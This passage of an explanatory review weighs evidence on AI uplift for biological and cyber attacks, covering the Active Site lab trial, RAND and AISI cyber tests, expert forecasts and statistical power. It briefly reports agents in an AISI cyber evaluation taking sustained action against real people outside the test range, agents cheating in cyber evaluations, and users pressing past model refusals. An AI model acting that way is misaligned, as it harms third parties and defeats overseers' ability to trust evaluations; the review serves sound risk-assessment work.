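The model also gives an uplift of 1.32 for the core sequence, where the raw ratio was 0.79. The raw ratio depends on nine finishers, whereas the model uses all 765 passes and failures. But more than three-quarters of the passes were in pipetting and cell culture, so the estimate for the core sequence depends on the assumption that help with those two tasks is some guide to help with the harder ones.

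An uplift of 1.42 on each of three steps would multiply to about 2.9, but the model's estimate for three tasks together is only 1.32. Part of the reason is probably that most people who complete all three are capable enough to have a good chance without AI, so they have less to gain from it. Modest uplift on single tasks may therefore compound less than multiplying it across the steps of an attack would suggest.

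Researchers who choose an analysis after the fact can keep trying methods until one gives an interesting answer. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by labelling the analysis as post hoc and publishing their code. They also fitted four versions of the model, kept the one that best predicted results left out of the fitting, and reported that the others gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But they decided to pool the tasks only after the main outcome proved uninformative, and all four versions rest on similar assumptions.

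The pooled estimate of 1.42 is a sensible best guess about 2025 models and a good starting point for designing another trial. It isn't a confirmed finding, and the interval includes no effect and even a negative effect. A new trial that registered in advance the pooled estimate as its main outcome would be much more convincing.

### How the participants used the models

People in the AI group wrote an average of 23 prompts a day. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a dish of cells or an unfamiliar machine might have saved a lot of typing. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models. Anyone who uploaded images only to Claude was counted as never having uploaded one.

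Participants who used the models more weren't significantly more successful. Hong and colleagues could check this only for cell culture, the one main task with enough successes, and the estimate is consistent with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large advantage. The comparison is also hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask more questions. Participants' scores on a non-verbal reasoning test at the end of the trial did predict success.

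Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. A video can show how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to put into words. But the AI group had several models to choose from, which may have split their votes for AI, so the ranking doesn't show that they found YouTube more useful than all the models together.

Over the eight weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that an LLM would have helped them, while people in the AI group became less convinced that it did. One reason may be that the models were often wrong. Joe Torres told the Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Such errors are hard for beginners to notice. Hong and colleagues also suspect that four hours of training wasn't enough to teach people how to get good answers. If so, the trial's results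 underestimate what more practised users could do.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

The trial cost $1.9 million and produced hundreds of pages of conversations. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) published an article of lessons from the trial, which listed finding the wrong advice in these conversations as an unsolved problem. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND began work on this problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined a part of the DNA task that requires no manual skill, in which participants had to decide which of 17 pieces of DNA to join, and by which method.

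The original analysis suggested that this part had gone well. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 requested the right pieces. Only 12 went on to make both plasmids correctly, so it looked as if most people had failed because of poor laboratory technique.

But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, including the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong pieces, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 whose approach could have worked. The success rate among people with a workable approach was 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

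This makes bad advice a much more plausible explanation for the trial's result. Suppose all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and succeeded as often as the 29 who actually used one. About 25 would have finished the task, which is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The AI group would then have been clearly ahead instead of slightly behind. This scenario is generous, because the people who chose correctly were probably more capable in other ways, and even a better model wouldn't have persuaded all 60 to follow its advice.

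The recount covers only the AI group. Without the same figures for the internet group, it can't show whether the models led people to choose worse approaches than they would have chosen without them. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed, so lack of practical skill or time remained a serious obstacle. The analysts also picked this part of the task after the results were known, partly because they expected LLMs to be good at it. The recount explains one failure well, but it doesn't show how often bad advice caused the failures in other tasks.

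Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. Both changes should matter most to novices, who write poor prompts and can't spot wrong answers. This is a good reason not to treat the trial's result as an estimate for current models. But we can't infer from better advice in one part of one task how many more people would finish, and no public laboratory trial seems to have tested novices with 2026 models.

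Other tests suggest that the newer models still have weaknesses in laboratory work. In *LabBench* (a different test from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

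The criteria came from what each laboratory had decided, though other choices may also have been sensible. These decisions were probably harder than most of those in the Active Site trial. Still, Reilly and colleagues found that, when given a one-sentence hint, the agents often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A trained biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't.

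Developers are also starting to test models on the kind of evidence people see in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. Earlier benchmarks mostly relied on images chosen for scientific papers, which may be less ambiguous than what a beginner sees in a dish. The new benchmark should make it easier to tell whether a model can interpret a participant's photograph, but it doesn't test whether the participant would think to take one.

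### Steps and people the trial left out

Participants in the Active Site trial had to identify the right materials, but they didn't have to buy them. They also worked in a fully equipped laboratory with safety officers nearby. An attacker would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and keep both secret. If AI helps with these steps too, the trial did not measure all of AI's effect.

The trial also didn't require participants to join the steps together. The organisers kept the tasks biologically separate for safety and supplied the DNA for virus production, so a mistake in the assembly task couldn't spoil the virus. "Completing the core sequence" meant passing three separate tests. In a real project, an unnoticed fault at one stage could ruin the next, so even the 5% to 7% who passed all three tests might not have managed a continuous version.

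Other rules made the work harder than it would be in real life. Participants couldn't study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. Both groups faced these restrictions, but a longer deadline might still have raised or lowered the measured uplift.

No one seems to have published a controlled laboratory trial with trained biologists. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know. In the Active Site trial, people with more biology experience didn't gain noticeably more or less from AI in cell culture, but nobody had much experience, so we can't infer much about experts from this result. Experts might gain less because they need less help, or more because they ask better questions and reject bad answers. Active Site suggests that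 future trials could include doctoral students.

A novice might also avoid the manual work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two February studies, describes a person who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or a laboratory's robots carry it out. It argues that this would remove most of the physical barriers in the Active Site trial. That seems right for manual skill, but the person would have to send the design to a company whose staff might recognise it and refuse.

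*ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a small physical test of one part of this scenario. OpenAI's o4-mini guided a routine DNA assembly on a laboratory robot and worked out how much of each liquid to use. A human assistant gave the model the manufacturer's instructions, sent it photographs of the robot's workspace and told it where each ingredient was. The test had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the model added to what the assistant could have done alone.

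## Cyberattack trials, where the whole task can be run

Nearly all of a cyberattack takes place on computers, so researchers don't need a harmless stand-in like the ones in laboratory trials. They can build a practice network (a cyber range), tell a person or an AI agent to take it over, and see whether the attack works. Then they can reset the network and start again.

Most of the work in a cyber test goes into building the range, and repeating the test is cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits each run on its ranges to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the cost of such a run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Ten runs cost less than $1,000, whereas the Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Romero-Severson and colleagues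 point out that laboratory studies can also take months to plan and run.

These tests are harmless only if the attack stays inside the range. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. Testing without internet access is safer but less realistic.

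### People with chatbots

AISI also commissioned RAND to run a randomized controlled trial with human attackers, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial tested 157 people below expert level, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds, between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest worked without AI. Both groups attempted three attack chains from start to finish, whereas participants in the Active Site trial did separate tasks.

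AI made little statistically significant difference to how many people completed the chains. Almost nobody completed the harder ones with or without AI, so only the easiest chain could provide much evidence about uplift. On that chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

Aguirre and colleagues say the evidence of a larger effect on novices is limited. If each group had 40 novices, for example, and 30% finished without AI and 48% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gain would run from about −3 to +39 points. The trial could easily have missed a worrying benefit. Technical participants may also have gained less because more of them could finish the easy chain unaided.

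Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to continue but didn't help equally with all the later questions. The Active Site trial had a similar pattern, in which people with AI got further but were no more likely to finish.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't significant either. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have failed, their times would make the AI group look slower, and the figures would understate how much time AI saved.

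Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Like RAND's earlier trial on biological attacks, this trial measured the models together with their safeguards.

Two other comparisons suggest that AI helps less skilled people make progress. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, named after hackers' slang for an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's programs, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those who had AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers a 72-hour competition in which about 73% of 120 teams with AI agents finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 teams without them. The gap was largest among lower-ranked teams. But the teams chose whether to use AI, and those that set up an agent may have been more skilled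 or more committed to begin with.

### Agents working alone

RAND then gave its challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours, and almost none of them completed the harder challenges.

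Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same. This is plausible, because their prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. But they didn't have novices run the agent, and they occasionally had to step in when a process got stuck. They also switched from chatbots to an agent and from 2025 models to newer ones at the same time, so the retest can't show how much each change contributed.

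In one case, a model used what a different model had already done to the target, so its run took less time and money. Testers have to restore the target before every run to count independent successes.

The trial measured what people achieve with AI, and the retest measured what AI achieves alone. Only the trial had a comparison group, so only it measured uplift. The same agent success rate can represent very different amounts of uplift for different attackers. For a novice who would otherwise fail, almost all of it could be uplift, provided the novice can set up the agent and the agent doesn't refuse. A professional team that would succeed anyway might save only time and money.

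AISI's ranges also test agents alone, but on longer attacks. RAND used *capture the flag* challenges, in which the attacker must find something hidden in a vulnerable system. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute moved beyond such challenges because they were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

One of the ranges, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps lets testers compare models even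 when none reaches the end.

Unlike the separate laboratory tasks, these runs show how errors accumulate over a whole sequence. To finish all 32 steps in 30% of runs, a model needs an average success rate of about 96.3% per step, given success at the earlier ones. Raising that average to 98.4% doubles the share of finished runs to 60%. A newer version of Mythos Preview reached 60% in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The table adds later results, and its intervals are calculated only from the counts.

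| Range | Model | Runs finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as three against six about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that the earlier one had not finished, which strengthens the case for a real improvement. With about 40 runs of each version, testers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. They can pay for more runs, whereas RAND's trial of biological attack planning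 would have needed over a hundred teams to detect the small difference it observed.

When a model reaches the goal, testers still need to check how it got there. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The results also depend on the token budget, since Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit.

### A network without defenders

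In The Last Ones, the designers planted a route for the attacker to find, so the trials leave open whether a model could succeed on a network without a planted route. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted route, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

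In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. The typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Both models found routes that the designers hadn't intended, so their success can't be attributed to a route the designers had planted.

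However, twelve successes on one network show only that a model can reliably take over that network. Estimating what share of other networks it could take over requires testing it on a sample of them. A single range can also make progress look abrupt. Success on Zero Energy jumped from 0% to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two models on a variety of real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Success rose less there, from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any at the highest level.

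The exercises also don't cover an attack entirely from start to finish. The Last Ones begins after the attacker has gained access to the network. Zero Energy was meant to begin outside the network, but a setup error let the models reach internal systems directly, though they had no login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. The exercise also ends once the model has gained control, whereas a criminal would still have to steal something valuable or extort money, and avoid arrest.

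Zero Energy was simpler than most company networks in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that it was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. The testers also turned off a usual Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. But many real networks may be easier targets. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

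The most important omission from these trials is human defenders. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to investigate and respond. Haigh therefore warns, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable team. A 30% success rate gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, but a team that notices the first attempt can make the next four much harder.

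Testers can add defenders to a trial. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended systems at the same time. Whether the defenders did better than the attackers depended heavily on the definition of a successful defence, because fixing a flaw is easier than fixing it while keeping the service running and every intruder out. Sperisen and colleagues also want tests with active defenders, but warn that these cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

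AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, and it tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled. A person using the public versions would face those safeguards and the company's monitoring. The tests are therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of what a particular attacker could get them to do.

### Why cyber results say little about biology and chemistry

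In a cyber range, the agent carries out the attack itself. It can try something, quickly see whether it worked and try again many times in one run. AISI watched the Astra models form hypotheses, test them and repair their own tools. An agent working this way on a biological weapon would need someone to do physical experiments, some of which take days or weeks and give ambiguous results. It would also need materials, equipment and somewhere to work unnoticed. Chemical weapons also require physical production and release.

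RAND's participants mostly failed when using chatbots, but a few months later an agent succeeded without human participants. Replacing people with an agent is much harder in a laboratory, where Romero-Severson and colleagues think the main barrier for an untrained person is more often skill than knowledge. Even in the small robot test of DNA assembly, the model needed a human assistant.

Laboratory work differs from hacking in the judgement it requires as well as the manual skill. GPT-6 Astra reliably took over Zero Energy but rarely chose the right next experiment in the test by Reilly and colleagues, so success at hacking is a poor guide to judgement in the laboratory. AISI also cautions in its July comparison that its cyber results don't support inferences about other capabilities.

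Cyber tests show that models can keep a long project going and recover from mistakes. These abilities could matter for the parts of biological work done on a computer, such as running design tools. Researchers would have to test agents on those tasks directly to find out how much.

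## Expert judgement and forecasts

Researchers can't observe a real attack in an experiment, so someone has to judge how much an effect measured in a test would change the risk of one. Righetti gives an example in the abstract of the report on lone-wolf attacks. Suppose AI increased the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and had a significant effect in a study of the operational side of an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic from a lone-wolf attack might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

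The abstract equates the increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. A laboratory trial could provide evidence about the ten percentage points, but not about how many of the newly capable people would try, how many the police would stop, or how many people an epidemic would kill.

### From a question to a number

The nuclear power industry has long relied on expert elicitation, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to AI. The paper uses a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's.

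The organisers begin by choosing a panel, which can include specialists, who know the subject, or *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly in short tournaments about world events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, lists LLMs standing in for experts as a third option. Some participants worried that nobody had validated this approach, though there was also strong interest in testing it. A simulated panel costs little to run, but the LLMs draw on much the same published sources that people use.

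The organisers then define the event precisely enough that people can later agree whether it happened. "A biological attack" is too vague, because it could mean anything from contaminating a salad bar to starting a pandemic. The definition also determines which causes count. One survey discussed below covers "human-caused" outbreaks, which include laboratory accidents, so its figures aren't estimates of terrorism alone.

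Each expert answers alone at first, so that nobody's estimate influences the others. In a common format, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament on existential risks with 170 participants, half of them superforecasters and half subject experts. They submitted forecasts, discussed them online with others of the same type, and could then revise them. Discussion can correct a misread question or spread a useful fact, but it can also spread a confident person's mistake.

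Finally, the organisers combine the answers. If five experts say 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%. The mean depends almost entirely on the expert who said 10%. The median would be the same if that expert had said 50%. This stability is useful if the answer was careless, but not if the expert knew something the others didn't.

### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

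The most cited estimates for AI and biology come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute surveyed 22 superforecasters and 46 experts from places such as leading molecular biology laboratories and biosecurity think tanks. Twenty-seven of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew only one. TIME reports that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

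Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They estimated it again for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, and for some combinations of capabilities and safeguards. The table gives the experts' median answers to four of these questions.

| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
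| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do so, but strong safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards would remove about 90% of the increase in the influenza scenario. They include protection against attempts to bypass a model's refusals, and a legal requirement that companies selling custom-made DNA screen their customers and orders. The institute's fuller description also includes a requirement that developers of the most advanced models keep the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, private. Developers still publish the weights of capable models, so the 0.4% figure doesn't describe the present situation.

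Strangely, the experts gave a higher estimate for a good test score than for a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza virus. The difference is small, and medians from 46 people are imprecise, but the influenza scenario is so much closer to a weapon that its estimate should have been clearly higher. Perhaps the experts took the test score as a sign of very powerful AI in general. Or they may have answered "several times worse" to any alarming scenario, since their estimates rose by about as much for several other capabilities.

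AI met the VCT condition almost immediately. In April 2025 the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 matched the best of five teams of virologists, a result most participants had not expected until after 2030. The institute thinks models have probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. No public study shows that AI has met the influenza condition. In the Active Site trial, only about 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, and those tasks involved a simpler virus.

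The forecasts don't support TIME's headline claim that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The experts were imagining that AI had reached, by early 2026, a level that most of them didn't expect until years later. They may have pictured a system far more capable than o3 in other ways too.

A later survey by the institute suggests that passing the test didn't have the predicted effect on expert opinion. The institute ran it after August 2025, months after o3's result, and the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3% rather than the predicted 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the second survey had a larger share of superforecasters and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Developers had also strengthened their safeguards in the meantime. Asking the original experts again would be a better check, and the institute told TIME it planned to do so.

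### Seventy-seven forecasts of one trial

The later survey also offered a rare chance to check forecasts against results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they knew them. The main question was how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

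| Group | Internet only | With AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. The uplift figures for the forecasters come from comparing medians, so they only approximate the uplift individual forecasters expected.

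The forecast of 27% was about five times too high because it multiplied two errors. The forecasters overestimated novices' success rate without AI by a factor of 1.8 and the relative uplift from AI by a factor of 2.8.

The error about difficulty could be due to chance. If the true completion rate had been 12%, there would still have been about a 9% chance that five or fewer of the 76 people in the internet group finished. The virologists' forecast of 30% is harder to attribute to chance, since it implies about 23 finishers. People who have done this work for years may have forgotten how hard it was to learn.

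Forecasters predicted that 21 participants in the AI group would finish, but only four did, a gap too large for chance to explain. They may still have been right about relative uplift, which the trial measured too imprecisely to settle. Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio, which includes the 2.25 implied by the forecasts. Their later analysis, which pooled all the tasks, suggests that 2.25 is too high but doesn't quite rule it out.

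Parry and colleagues rank the superforecasters as the most accurate group and the virologists as the least, which is true for the success rates. But the virologists' implied relative uplift of 1.3 was the closest to the trial's result, and almost identical to the pooled estimate of 1.32. The virologists mainly misjudged how well novices would do, rather than how much AI would help them. The differences between the groups are also uncertain, because none of the reported comparisons was statistically significant, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result.

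The recount by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests one reason forecasters expected too much from AI. More than half of the participants who had requested the right pieces of DNA then used an approach that could not work. Forecasters may have correctly judged how much good advice would help a novice, but overestimated how often 2025 models would give it.

These forecasters overestimated AI's performance in the laboratory, whereas the institute's earlier panel had underestimated its performance on the VCT. Adjusting every forecast about AI in the same direction would therefore correct one error and make the other worse.

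One wrong prediction is weak evidence about the forecasters' general reliability, because all 77 people predicted the same trial and a single surprise could make nearly all of them wrong at once. It also doesn't show whether their estimates of epidemic risk were too high. The 15 people who did best on 12 questions about the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, but opinions within both groups varied far more than the difference between these medians.

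### How the result changed their estimates

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This change is consistent with what they thought the trial could show, though it may seem small after such a large error. Parry and colleagues had also asked for estimates of the risk under different hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median estimate was 0.7% if 5% of participants succeeded without AI and 25% succeeded with it. It was 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded and 0.3% if only 5% did.

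These answers roughly fit a formula in which the risk is 0.2% plus 0.02 percentage points for every 1% of novices who succeed. On this reading, about two-thirds of the 0.3% would come from accidents, trained people and states, regardless of novices' laboratory skill, and a trial of beginners provides little evidence about those sources. Forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus by much more than their estimates of outbreak risk.

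### Little feedback and shared sources

Forecasts of large epidemics can hardly be checked against outcomes in the way weather forecasts can. A forecaster who often gives a 30% chance of rain soon finds out whether it rains on about 30% of those days. But the chance of ten years without a large epidemic is 97% if the true annual risk is 0.3%, and still 86% if the risk is 1.5%. Even a century without one would be only about three times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calls the tournament's forecasts probably the best that exist, while acknowledging that experts and superforecasters disagreed substantially. The forecasts may still be poor even if they are the best available.

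A single median also hides how much forecasters disagree. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, or at most one outbreak in 20,000 years, while another quarter put it at 1% or more, or at least one in 100 years. A policy that makes sense at 1% could be a waste of money at 0.005%, so the median of 0.3% is not enough to judge whether the policy is worthwhile.

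The range of forecasts narrowed considerably in the second round, after forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's predictions. Some of this agreement reflects evidence, but some may come from forecasters moving towards the group, which would make the panel look better informed without making it more accurate.

Different panels aren't fully independent either. Righetti was a senior author of the Active Site trial, and Righetti's report thanks three other members of that team, as well as the Forecasting Research Institute for help with a survey. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the institute's 2025 study, works at SecureBio, which created the VCT. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it makes agreement weaker evidence. The institute's first panel put the risk at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza virus, and the second put it at 1.3% if half of the trial's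 participants succeeded. Members of the second panel could have read the first study, so the second estimate may not independently confirm the first.

Public panels also lack classified information. Intelligence agencies may know about plots that failed early or groups that are looking for scientists, which would be direct evidence of how many attempts occur. Seeing this evidence could raise or lower a panel's estimates, but it wouldn't necessarily make them accurate, since people tend to trust information more when it is secret.

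These are good reasons to distrust the numbers, but a decision made without them still relies on judgement. An official who reads the Active Site trial and decides the risk is acceptable has also assumed something about who would attack and how much laboratory skill matters. If the official never states those assumptions, nobody can tell which ones a later study contradicts. The forecasters wrote down 12% and 27%, so they could see what they got wrong. Righetti, writing for METR, says that novices' ability without AI had been a major point of disagreement before the trial and that forecasts registered in advance gave the result a useful reference point.

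After seeing the results, forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the answers for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, which shows only that the forecasters' best guesses were close together. That range would be suspiciously narrow as a prediction interval, because one more finisher in a group of 77 changes the result by 1.3 percentage points. The forecasters made their guesses before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that models from 2026 avoid several of the earlier mistakes, so they may have lowered their expectations too far.

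## What a positive or a null result can show

After the Active Site trial, some forecasters lowered their estimates of outbreak risk and others left them unchanged. How much the result should have changed their estimates depends partly on how likely the trial was to miss a real effect. A *null result* is a finding of no statistically significant difference. It can mean that AI didn't help, or that AI helped but the trial was too small to show it.

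### What the interval rules out

Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the three core tasks, a relative uplift of 0.79. The 95% *confidence interval* runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. Roughly, the interval covers the effects that fit the data reasonably well, so AI could have cut the novices' success rate to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI.

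The result looks more informative in percentage points than as a ratio. Hong and colleagues report a difference of −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. They had designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of 21.6 points and a ratio of 2.15. The data rule out that gain but not that ratio, because doubling a very low success rate adds only a few points.

According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means many extra successes per hundred novices, but it is less reassuring if the concern is the ratio of success rates with and without AI, because these ratios multiply across the steps of an attack.

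### How the trial lost its power

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. They assumed that 58.5% of the novices without AI would assemble the DNA and 42% would produce the virus, but the actual figures were 18% and 12%. For cell culture, they assumed 53%, close to the actual 55%.

Under the original assumptions, about 14 people would have finished in the internet group and 31 in the AI group. Chance typically shifts a gap like that by five or six people, so a gap of 17 would have been easy to see. At the actual success rate, a doubling would mean about ten finishers instead of five. Chance typically shifts that gap of five by three or four people, so it would often hide the difference.

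Hong and colleagues used the internet group's actual success rate to estimate the trial's power at about 36% if AI doubles the odds of success and 73% if it triples them. The 36% figure may be too high, since a direct calculation for the exact test they used gives about 25%.

A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

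Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 from a power of 80%. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or about 320 people per group. The table compares this with other cases.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
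|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 66 | 110 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 | 530 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 3,800 |
| 6.6% | 33% | 32 | 53 |

At Active Site's cost per participant, a trial with 640 people would cost about $8 million. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, which would give better estimates of the success rate, and longer trials, which would let more people finish. Researchers could also choose an easier outcome, but they would learn less about the hard steps of an attack.

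The last row of the table is relevant to the common complaint that the trial was underpowered. Like OpenAI, Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift. Active Site's 77 people per group were enough to meet that standard for a fivefold uplift, even at the low success rates. If a doubling would already be worrying, the trial was far too small. Choosing between these thresholds requires a threat model.

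### Showing that an effect is small

A study can fail to find an effect without showing that the effect is small. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend *equivalence tests* for null results. In an ordinary test, researchers start by assuming that AI makes no difference and check whether the data contradict this. In an equivalence test, they start by assuming that the effect is at least as large as a stated limit. If the data contradict this, they can conclude that the effect is smaller than the limit. The usual version tests an upper and a lower limit, though only the upper one matters for safety.

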